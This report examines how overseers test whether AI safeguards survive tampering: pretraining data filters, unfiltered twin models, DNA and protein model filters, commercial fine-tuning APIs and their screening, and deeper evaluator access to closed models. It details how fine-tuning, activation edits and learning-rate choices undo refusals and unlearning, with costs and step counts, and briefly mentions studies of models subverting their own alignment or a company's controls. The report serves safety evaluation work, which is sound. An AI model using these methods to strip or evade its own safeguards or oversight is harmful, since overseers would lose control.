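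Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but fine-tuning the model and supplying the abstract together beat every defence the team tried. The team argues that a person who can find the right paper can simply read it, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for a single abstract, but the argument is weaker for a model that can search hundreds of papers and combine them.

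### When a test needs a twin

Attacking a filtered model takes only fine-tuning. An overseer can download the model, fine-tune it on the subject removed from its training data, and test what it can do. This is enough to decide whether to release that one model, because the decision doesn't depend on why the attack worked or failed.

To show that the filter caused the resistance, the tester also needs a model of the same design that was pretrained in the same way but without the filter. If a filtered model still does badly on biology after 10,000 steps of training, the filter may be the reason, but the model may also learn slowly in general or be bad at multiple-choice questions. Comparing the two models helps to tell these explanations apart.

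The unfiltered twin's score also defines full recovery. If the twin scores 43 percent, an attacked model that reaches 43 percent has regained everything the filter removed, however low that score seems. O'Brien and colleagues also used their twin to test whether a filtered model scored low because it was unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. They gave both models extra practice at multiple-choice questions, and each gained about two points on biology, so unfamiliarity with the format didn't explain the filtered model's low score.

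Making a twin means paying for pretraining again, which costs about $46,000 for one of these models at the prices in the last section. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 compute contract for all their pretraining. If a frontier model cost $30 million to train, its twin would cost roughly the same, and nobody is likely to spend that on an audit.

A developer that filters its pretraining data may already have a nearly identical model trained without the filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining models from scratch at Anthropic on data without harmful information about weapons. The filter lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent relative to random guessing. Measuring that drop requires an unfiltered model, which an overseer could ask to test.

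Testers who don't have an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data can use a different model for comparison. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half, so Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which had no such cut. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well on biology. They suggest that an attacker may therefore see little quick improvement from training gpt-oss on more biology. But the two models may differ in many other ways, and halving a dataset is a much milder change than removing it.

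Maiwald and colleagues mention a training method that could produce two models from one pretraining run, one with knowledge of a dangerous subject and one without. It confines that knowledge to a small part of the model's weights, so the developer can delete that part before release and keep the complete model for trusted users. The pair would help an overseer test this method, but not an ordinary data filter. To practice testing ordinary filters, anyone can download the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

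### Filters on models of DNA and proteins

Biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Many are small enough for researchers to pretrain repeatedly, and their developers typically release the weights, which makes them good subjects for testing filters.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to Evo 2, a DNA model with 7 billion parameters. Evo 2's developers had left out of its pretraining data any viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on such viruses but held back one species. Within 50 steps, or 0.72 H100-hours, it could predict the held-back species' sequences about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. This worked only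 when the fine-tuning data included close relatives. When they held back a whole genus, the next larger grouping, one test showed no significant improvement even after 2,000 steps.

They also tested how well the model could rank the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Its correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect, rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 H100-hours, or about $85. But fitting a simple formula to the model's activations, without fine-tuning, gave almost the same result, 0.159. So some of the knowledge was in the weights despite the filter, and a tester who looked only at the model's ordinary predictions would have missed it. Wei and colleagues caution that these correlations are modest and don't show a real-world threat.

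The study had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it used ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included viruses. After the attack, Evo 2 performed nearly as well as ESM-2. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter.

Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by pretraining their own matched models. Using Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, they trained ESM-2 models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. At the largest size, leaving out viral proteins lowered the correlation for viral mutations by 0.124 and barely changed performance on other proteins. Most of that drop came from one family of viruses.

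Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79. Pretraining a 3-billion-parameter twin would cost about $19,000, based on the 6PD rule and the study's assumptions about chip speed and price. That is about 240 times the cost of undoing the filter. AISI calls the filter effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

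The experiment tested one type of model, with one seed per model. It also left out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for protein sequences because most of the relevant ones are public. Data might be harder to find for an attacker who wanted to restore practical laboratory knowledge to a language model.

### Do results from small models carry over?

O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models are the largest here with a public counterpart, and frontier models are much larger. The evidence on how filtering works as models grow is partly encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out medical content as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tested removing individual words and word pieces as well as removing whole documents. With the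 most thorough word-level filtering, the largest model was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 30 times less. Both gaps widened as the models grew.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without a filter but by only 0.071 with one.

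The two studies seem to disagree about how durable the effect is. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need more. Much of this disagreement may arise because Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on more text, as developers usually do, whereas Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same 315 billion tokens.

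By the 6PD rule, the protein model with 150 million parameters needed roughly 0.3 to 0.5 billion tokens to recover, and the one with 3 billion parameters needed 0.8 to 1.3 billion. So a model 20 times larger needed at most about four times as much fine-tuning data. If pretraining data had also grown twentyfold, the ratio of fine-tuning data to pretraining data would probably have fallen, although longer pretraining might have left more for fine-tuning to recover.

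The hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters gives a rough idea of the cost at larger sizes. If 300 million tokens were still enough to undo a filter, one attack would take about 167 chip-hours and cost $490. If the text had to grow in proportion to the model, the attack would need 4.4 billion tokens and cost about $7,200. A serious attacker could afford either, but might not be able to get enough suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues made two passes through a collection of 24,453 papers. Reaching 4.4 billion tokens would take either a much larger collection or 29 passes through the same papers, and the model may learn less from each repeat.

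Tests on small models may also overstate how useful filtering would be at the frontier. A small model usually can't work out a subject it wasn't trained on, but a frontier model might infer it from related science or look it up. Access to a browser was one of the two things that helped gpt-oss most in biology.

The most direct test of this would take a large filtered model, teach it the missing material and then train it using RL with access to a browser. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It doesn't need an unfiltered twin, but it does need RL software, many chips and the missing text. An overseer could get that text most easily from the developer, whose filter has already identified it.

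## What developers' fine-tuning APIs can and cannot test

An overseer who has no chips and no copy of the weights can test a closed model by buying fine-tuning from its developer. A run costs tens of dollars, and the result shows what a paying customer could get the service to do. The result is much weaker evidence of how easily someone with the weights could remove the model's safeguards, because the developer controls most of the training and adds other safeguards around it. Fine-tuning of closed models is also becoming hard to buy.

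### From upload to answer

OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning API in August 2023, and thousands of organizations then used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. A job starts with a file of example conversations, each showing a user's message and the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI requires at least ten examples, according to its customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. The customer uploads the file, picks a model and a training method, and waits minutes or hours for the job to finish.

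Software screens the examples for harmful content before any training. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Foundry cloud service, also screens training examples. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an older guide that covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, includes a sample rejection message. The message lists the types of harm found, such as violence and self-harm, but not the examples responsible. The tester therefore learns roughly why a dataset failed but not what would have passed. Published research has found that customers can evade this kind of screening, so a dataset that passes may still be harmful.

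The tester can set the number of passes through the training data, the batch size (how many examples go into each step), the random seed and a multiplier for the learning rate. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the service applies this multiplier to the learning rate used in pretraining. Developers of closed models rarely publish that rate, so the tester can double the learning rate but usually can't know its actual value.

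Microsoft says it fine-tunes with LoRA. OpenAI says only that it uses "supervised fine-tuning", so an outside tester can't tell whether a job uses LoRA or full fine-tuning, or whether OpenAI mixes its own safety examples into the training. Both companies report how well the model is fitting the customer's examples. This helps a little, because if the fit hardly improves, the training was probably too weak to test the safeguards.

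When training ends, the developer tests the new model before letting the customer use it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for this check, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing "illicit" acts. None specifically covers biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, so help with a pathogen would presumably count as illicit advice. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category failed. The guide doesn't give the pass marks or the test questions. Microsoft's older guide describes a simulated conversation with the model. The service then records only whether customers may deploy the model, and customers can't change the thresholds.

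A model that passes stays on the developer's servers, usually behind filters that screen both prompts and answers. When a request trips one of Microsoft's filters, the customer gets an error message identifying the category, so a tester can distinguish requests the filter blocked from those the model refused. If a service doesn't flag its blocks, the tester has to guess whether the filter or the model stopped a request.

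OpenAI also sold a form of reinforcement learning in which the customer supplied prompts and a grader instead of example answers. Of the services an outside customer could buy, this came closest to the experiment that Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss, but it still differed greatly. OpenAI applied the same screening and 13-category check, and offered only o4-mini. OpenAI also warns that this method can't teach a task at which the model never succeeds, so if a model refuses every attempt, there is nothing for the training to reward.

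### The service or the weights

A tester who fine-tunes a model through the API and then counts harmful answers could be trying to measure how well the whole service protects against a malicious customer, or how well the refusals in the weights survive fine-tuning. The API is the right place for the first measurement, because a malicious customer has to get past the screening, the check and the filters too.

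Suppose a tester submits 40 jobs to a fine-tuning service. The data screening rejects 8 of them and the safety check blocks 12 of the trained models, which leaves 20 models the tester can query. The worst of these complies with 15 percent of dangerous requests. That figure is a fair measure of the service's safeguards, at least against a customer who makes 40 attempts.

That figure is almost useless for assessing the weights. A sweep is supposed to find the most harmful model, but the safety check removed the most harmful ones before the tester could query them. The 12 blocked models might comply with 30 percent of requests or with 95 percent. The 8 rejected jobs never ran, and they probably contained the most harmful data.

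The 20 surviving models are also hard to interpret. A refusal from one of them may mean that the original safety training held. But the tester may have had to use mild examples to pass the screening, the learning rate may have been too low, or a filter may have blocked the answer. An overseer, unlike a customer, has reason to care which explanation is right, because only the original safety training would hinder someone who stole the weights.

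Blocked fine-tuning jobs still provide useful evidence. If the check blocks a model for giving illicit advice, the training evidently changed the model's behavior, and the check stopped the attack. An overseer should report those jobs separately, since counting them as failed attacks would credit the model's resistance to fine-tuning instead of the check.

A test result for the fine-tuning service also goes out of date faster than one for the model itself. The developer can tighten or loosen its screening at any time without telling customers, whereas a dated version of a model is supposed to keep the same weights. An overseer relying on this kind of test would have to repeat it every few months.

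### What happened with GPT-4o-mini

The closest published example of an overseer's test through an API is a study by Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada, done on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, the two harmless datasets they had used for their open-weight models. Both are general collections of questions and answers, which they cut to 14,624 examples each.

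Fine-tuning for five passes through Alpaca cost $17.42, and five through Dolly, which has longer examples, cost $37.95. The repeated runs used only Alpaca to save money. Five copies trained on Alpaca and one on Dolly come to about $125. At the same prices, a sweep of 40 runs would cost roughly $700 to $1,500, so money doesn't stop an overseer from testing a small closed model like this one.

Limited control over training was a bigger problem. OpenAI allowed a maximum batch size of 32, half the size used for the open models. It also kept only the last three checkpoints, one per pass through the data. The earliest fine-tuned copy available for testing had already been through three passes of 457 steps each, or 1,371 steps in total. Attackers have undone refusal training within dozens of steps, so on a harmful dataset, refusals could have collapsed completely before that checkpoint. A tester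 can get around this by paying for separate, shorter jobs, but each one goes through the queue and the safety check again. In the log that Fraser and colleagues published, training took about 42 minutes and the safety check another 13.

OpenAI flagged the account of researchers at a government laboratory and warned them by email that they had been generating text for political campaigning, which its terms of service forbid. The cause was almost certainly their safety benchmark, in which 10 of the 440 unsafe requests ask the model to promote political beliefs. The researchers couldn't resolve the issue with OpenAI before their deadline, so they dropped those 10 requests and used the other 430. An institute that planned to ask a few hundred questions about pathogens would want an agreement with the developer before it started.

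Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly made every open model fulfil more unsafe requests, but the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer than the original on average, though the copies varied a lot. Qi and colleagues used this service in 2023 and found that the same two datasets made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful.

Fraser and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added safeguards, either during training or when the model answers. They call this responsible but rightly concede that they can't say much about the direct effect of fine-tuning on safety. The check in the log can't be the whole explanation, because a check that only passes or blocks a model doesn't make it safer than the one the customer started with. OpenAI may have mixed refusals into the training data or put a stricter filter in front of fine-tuned models, or GPT-4o-mini may respond differently to this data. A customer can't tell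 which of these explanations is correct from what they can see.

The copy trained on Dolly complied less often than the original model, but it produced some abusive text, including a threat to kill someone for voting. Fraser and colleagues saw nothing like this from the original. A tester who counted only refusals would have recorded an improvement.

These results all concern harmless data. The study is decent evidence that OpenAI's service in mid-2025 kept ordinary customers from accidentally weakening a model's refusals, but it didn't test a deliberate attack.

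### What is still on sale

OpenAI is now closing the service in stages. The dates for new jobs come from its current notices, and the October date comes from an August version of its *Deprecations*.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New jobs for organizations that had never fine-tuned a model |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
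| 23 October 2026 | o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions, and with them the only model for reinforcement learning |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for everyone else |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with their fine-tuned versions |

An overseer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have about a week to query it, and only those who were already customers in May can train one at all.

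OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists no model newer than April 2025 for fine-tuning. It lists the GPT-4.1 family for supervised training and for preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. It lists GPT-4o for training with images and o4-mini for reinforcement learning. OpenAI now tells customers of these models to move to GPT-6. A finding about how well GPT-4.1's safeguards survive fine-tuning may not apply to a model two generations later with different safety training.

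Microsoft is keeping some of the same models available for fine-tuning for longer. Under a June 2026 schedule, existing customers can train GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027. For anyone else, training was due to end when the original models retired in October. Microsoft also sells reinforcement learning on GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced that this service had reached "gated" general availability, meaning customers need approval. GPT-5 may be the newest OpenAI model that an overseer without existing access can fine-tune, but it is due to retire in February 2027 under the June schedule.

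According to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison, Google and Anthropic offered little more fine-tuning access. Anthropic offered fine-tuning for only one model, Claude 3 Haiku, which customers trained through Amazon's cloud.

Closing a fine-tuning API improves safety in one respect, because customers can no longer use it to remove the model's refusals. It also removes the need to test the service itself. But the model's weights can still be stolen, and outsiders can no longer run even limited fine-tuning tests on them without asking the developer first.

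### Renting the training

With open-weight models, by contrast, an overseer without chips can rent the training and keep most of the control. In November 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) announced a public preview of Programmed Training. The customer writes the training loop, the code that decides what happens at each step, and Microsoft runs it on its own chips. Tinker, which the *Bait* team's code uses for attacks on agents, divides the work similarly. Thinking Machines Lab launched it in 2025 with LoRA training for a range of open-weight models.

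Unlike a user of an ordinary fine-tuning API, someone who writes the training loop can choose what the training rewards, raise the learning rate gradually or all at once, and stop after 50 steps to save a copy of the model. These choices determined whether attacks on TAR worked.

A rented service also comes with the provider's code for training large mixture-of-experts models across many chips. Writing that code is the job an overseer is least likely to have staff for, but the tester still has to check it for bugs.

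Fine-tuning APIs can't test some attacks. A service that trains only LoRA matrices can't run full fine-tuning, and a provider may forbid harmful training data in its terms or suspend a customer who uploads it. An overseer could negotiate a contract allowing such data. If the provider refused, the overseer could rent bare chips, which give complete control but leave all the engineering to the tester.

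Microsoft's ordinary API also lets customers fine-tune a few open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. This is convenient for companies that want a customized model but a poor choice for testers, because the API limits how they can train models that anyone can download and train freely.

### What an unscreened API would add

A developer could make its fine-tuning API much more useful to overseers by switching off the data screening, the safety check and the output filters for a few approved accounts. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, and the software already exists. The table compares the ordinary service with this hypothetical one on each thing a tester has to control.

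| What the tester must control | Commercial API | Added by an unscreened version | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A dated version, fresh for each job | Models not yet on sale, if the developer agrees | Proof that it's the model customers use |
| Attack type | Supervised training, sometimes preference training or reinforcement learning | Nothing | Custom objectives, a choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, changes to activations |
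| Training data | Chat examples that pass the screening | Harmful chat examples | Plain text in its original form, such as whole papers |
| Settings | Passes, batch size, learning-rate multiplier | Nothing | Learning-rate schedule, optimizer, LoRA size |
| Checkpoints | The last three passes | Copies that would have failed the safety check | Copies from any chosen step |
| Repeated runs | A random seed, and as many runs as the tester can pay for | Less risk of losing the account halfway | Proof that the service hasn't changed between runs |
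| Questioning | Repeated questions, with filters on | Answers with the filters off | Activations and gradients |
| Grading | The tester's own grader | The harmful answers that filters would have withheld | Nothing |

Switching off the screening fixes the worst problem, which is not knowing what caused a refusal. If the tester can train on harmful examples and then use the resulting model without output filters, a refusal can come only from the model itself or from weak training. The tester can narrow down the cause by checking how well the model fitted the examples.

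The overseer would still have to trust many of the developer's claims. It could partly check that the evaluators' service offers the same model as the public service by putting the same few hundred questions to both before any fine-tuning. The answers won't match exactly, because the public service has its filters on, but large differences on harmless questions would suggest that the models are different.

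An unscreened API is probably enough to test a model protected only by refusal training, since plain supervised fine-tuning reliably breaks that kind of safeguard. If the tester breaks it through the API, no further testing is needed, because an attacker with the weights could do at least as well.

Failed attacks through a fine-tuning API can be misleading. Suppose a developer protected a closed model with TAR, and an overseer attacked it through an unscreened API whose learning rate started high. Qi and colleagues broke TAR with training that stayed stable at the start, but the API has no setting for how the learning rate starts. Lowering the whole rate might help, or it might make the attack too slow to finish. After 40 failed attempts, the overseer could easily report that the safeguard held, even though someone with the weights could break it by changing one line of code.

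## Deeper access to closed models without handing over the weights

A developer could let overseers choose the learning rate, write their own training objectives and edit activations while keeping the weights on its servers. Overseers who ask for this access should be able to explain why they want to fine-tune a model that no outsider can download.

### Why tamper with a closed model

Closed models should be tested against fine-tuning attacks because their weights could be stolen and because, where developers still sell fine-tuning, customers could use it to remove safeguards. These tests can also give early evidence of jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. A tester can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the worst answer they get is a lower bound on how bad the model's answers can be. If dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, a little training may bring it out faster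 than a search for the right prompt.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 copies of Llama 3 8B, all trained to unlearn hazardous biology. They used eight unlearning methods, saved eight copies during each method's training, and added a version of TAR released by its designers. They ran eleven attacks on every copy. Five used only prompts and stood in for future jailbreaks. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

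The table shows the scores on hazardous biology for four of the methods, using the best copy from each. The original model scored 70 percent, and guessing would score 25 percent.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

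A tester who had only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking removed the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought nearly all of it back. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by over 25 points. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, but the defended model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a test where the original scored 7.8.

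On 64 of the 65 copies, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks that used biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Some members of the research team, who worked with AISI, then tried a prompt attack they had kept secret from the others. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 copies.

Fine-tuning on biology papers therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. Milder tampering was better at showing which copies were most vulnerable to prompts. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the result of the worst prompt attack on each copy. Including tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

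The 65 copies are also weaker evidence than they sound, because 64 of them come from eight training methods applied to the same small model. Each prompt attack had to work on every question, whereas a patient user could tailor a prompt to one question. Fine-tuning also tended to beat prompts in a further experiment on nine models with refusal training, but that was too few models to show whether results from one kind of attack predicted results from the other. AISI's prompt attack did better than fine-tuning on five copies, so a failed fine-tuning attack can't rule out a jailbreak.

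### The case for testing the filters first

A cautious estimate may greatly overstate the risk from customers of a well-guarded closed model. In the circuit-breaking example, an attacker with stolen weights could reach 66 percent, while the best prompt attack reached only 28 percent. A customer would also have to get past the filters around the model, which the experiment didn't include, and the developer could ban the customer for trying. An institute with a few weeks of access might learn more by attacking those filters.

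Some advocates of deeper access accept part of this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that users can modify, either because the weights are public or because the developer sells fine-tuning. It also describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with details such as known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. This unusually deep access was for testing the filters.

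If a developer offers a model only through an API, without fine-tuning, it makes sense to test the filters first. But the result doesn't show how much harm the model could do if the filters failed or someone stole the weights. It also can't confirm a claim that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

### What each level of access permits

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model by depth. With black-box access, evaluators can only prompt the model, though it may be a version with the filters off. Grey-box access includes "unfiltered fine-tuning", meaning training on the evaluator's own data without screening that data, but fine-tuning with a custom objective requires white-box access.

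They then define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining these with the information and time that evaluators get. The table shows what each level would mean for a tampering test.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | Tampering tests it permits | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it before release, including helpful-only versions and earlier checkpoints, with filters on or off | None | Any measure of how much training would remove refusals or restore knowledge |
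| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on any data, change how it picks words and see token probabilities | Harmful and harmless fine-tuning, jailbreak-tuning, retraining on an unlearned or filtered subject | Embedding attacks, abliteration, objectives written to beat a particular defence |
| AL3 | Also read and change activations, see gradients, set custom objectives and inspect the filters directly | All of these, plus reinforcement learning if the service can generate and score attempts | An unfiltered twin, unless the developer already has one |

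The token probabilities in AL2 also allow the hidden-options test that O'Brien and colleagues used on filtered models.

The levels are a decent starting point for a contract. But they describe access for evaluating dangerous abilities in general, so they leave out several details a sweep depends on. AL2 doesn't specify who sets the learning rate, how many runs the tester gets, whether the service saves copies during training or who pays for the chips. A developer could offer a single fine-tuning job with fixed settings and call it AL2. An overseer would have to negotiate each of these points separately.

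The labels' meanings are already changing, too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopts the same three levels. But its AL3 includes access to the weights themselves, which isn't on the original list and is a very large difference for a developer worried about theft.

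### What the overseer has to take on trust

When the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer controls the machines, so the overseer always has to take something on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on a four-level scale, based partly on how much the auditor relies on the company's word. It places the best current practice at the lowest level. An auditor at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the paper describes the top two levels as not yet feasible.

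A developer can give an overseer access through an API built for evaluation. The overseer sends instructions or training code, the developer's servers run them, and the overseer gets back answers, scores and perhaps gradients. This is practical, since rented training services such as Tinker already work much like this for open-weight models. The overseer has to trust that the model behind the API is the one customers use and that the servers trained it as instructed. Gradients help the overseer check the training, because an overseer who can see them is more likely to notice when it has stalled.

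Alternatively, the overseer's staff can work on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information only to part of an audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Staff on site might also read the training code, check the logs and trace which version of the model went to customers, though they would still depend on the records being complete. The developer may be able to see everything they do on its equipment, including their test questions, and could later train a model to refuse exactly those questions. An institute with classified questions about weapons might therefore not want to bring them.

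Secure enclaves could protect both the developer and the overseer. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, and the chip can sign a statement of which software it loaded. The developer would put in the weights, the overseer would put in its attack and questions, and only the agreed results would come out. The overseer would have to trust the chip's maker. It would also have to trust the developer to load the same model customers use, because the signed statement covers only what is inside the enclave.

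These tools aren't ready for large tests. Charnock and colleagues say they probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Fully fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model takes around 200 chips, which would all have to be inside the protected system.

The developer could also run a test that the overseer designs. OpenAI has a less demanding process called methodology review. Stan Ventures, a marketing company, says this involves outside specialists checking the design of a test that uses very large datasets or training runs, instead of repeating it. METR reviewed the gpt-oss experiment this way. An overseer who designed the attack would have more influence than a reviewer, but would still have to trust the developer's engineers to try hard at an attack their employer would rather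 see fail. Even if nobody cheats, a badly chosen learning rate can spoil the test.

The overseer could guard against this by asking to query the saved copies of the model from every run, including failed runs. It could also have the developer run the same attack code on an open-weight model, such as gpt-oss-120b. The overseer would then repeat that attack on its own machines. If the developer's attack turned out much weaker, the overseer would have reason to suspect the developer's code or settings.

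The cheapest option is to skip the fine-tuning and ask for a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access because the evaluator only asks questions. A helpful-only version gives an overseer much of what they want if the model's only built-in safeguard is refusal training, since fine-tuning would almost certainly remove the refusals anyway. For example, a helpful-only gpt-oss with a browser would probably have come close to the biology scores in OpenAI's experiment.

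The overseer has to trust that the developer removed the refusals properly and didn't damage the model. The overseer can easily check both by counting refusals and by giving the helpful-only and released models the same general exams. But the overseer can't use a helpful-only model to measure how much training an attacker would need. It is also a poor test of unlearning or data filtering, because both models may be missing the same knowledge and the overseer can't try to restore it.

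### What developers have agreed to so far

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term in detail. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to standards mentioned in the Code, with AL1 as "best practice", AL2 as "the state of the art" and AL3 as "more innovative" methods. On that reading, a company could offer the minimum without letting anyone fine-tune its model. But Charnock and colleagues also point out that the Code expects tests of safeguards to include adversarial pressure, which may require fine-tuning, so the European Commission could interpret the Code as requiring fine-tuning access or not.

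The Code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. The sweep of 360 attacks on the hypothetical large model would take about 60,000 chip-hours, enough to keep roughly 90 chips busy day and night for four weeks, or 360 for one week. A tester with only a week would also have no time to find a bug and start again.

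Access has since become much deeper, at least in some respects. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This still counts as black-box access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools.

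OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the agreements cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and provide for a secure environment on site. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the agreements fall short of the promise.

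It isn't clear that any of these arrangements lets outsiders fine-tune a model. The published plans that go into detail are about other things:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
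- The consulting firm Accenture will test safeguards at Anthropic, among other work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That could mean fine-tuning attacks or only attempts to get past the filters.

Employee-like access at Anthropic might include fine-tuning, since some employees train models as part of their jobs. But METR's November assessment of Anthropic examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, not tampering. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model.

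These placements do solve the problem of time, since Apollo's four months is far longer than the 20 business days in the Code. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues for starting well before the final version is ready, partly because some risks arise while a company is using a model internally. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. An early checkpoint would give a tester time for a full sweep, but the developer may change the safety training before release, in which case the result would describe a safeguard that no longer exists. The sensible plan is to search for good settings on the early checkpoint and rerun the best ones on the final model.

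Even if an embedded team runs a fine-tuning attack, the public may not learn much about it. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is weaker for tampering results. For example, reporting that a model stopped refusing after 40 fine-tuning steps wouldn't help anyone build a better model, although it could encourage someone to steal the weights.

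### The security objections

Developers have good reasons to be careful about sharing weights. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the whole model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of accidental exposure. It is a strong argument against giving weights to many outsiders, and it also supports finding ways to test models without sharing their weights.

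Those ways have risks of their own. Charnock and colleagues list several:

- An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and studies its filters learns how to get around both, and that knowledge could leak.
- A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack.
- Token probabilities can give away details of a model's design, such as its size.
- People who evaluate several companies may carry one company's know-how to another.

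The last risk is plausible, since METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone at the company also has to spend time setting up the access and supervising it.

The RUSI report rates the risk of each kind of access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier labs. It rates "write" access, which covers fine-tuning, changing activations and altering safety controls, as the riskiest kind. The risk is "high" for manipulating the model, bypassing safety controls, turning the model into a weapon and retaining access after it should have ended.

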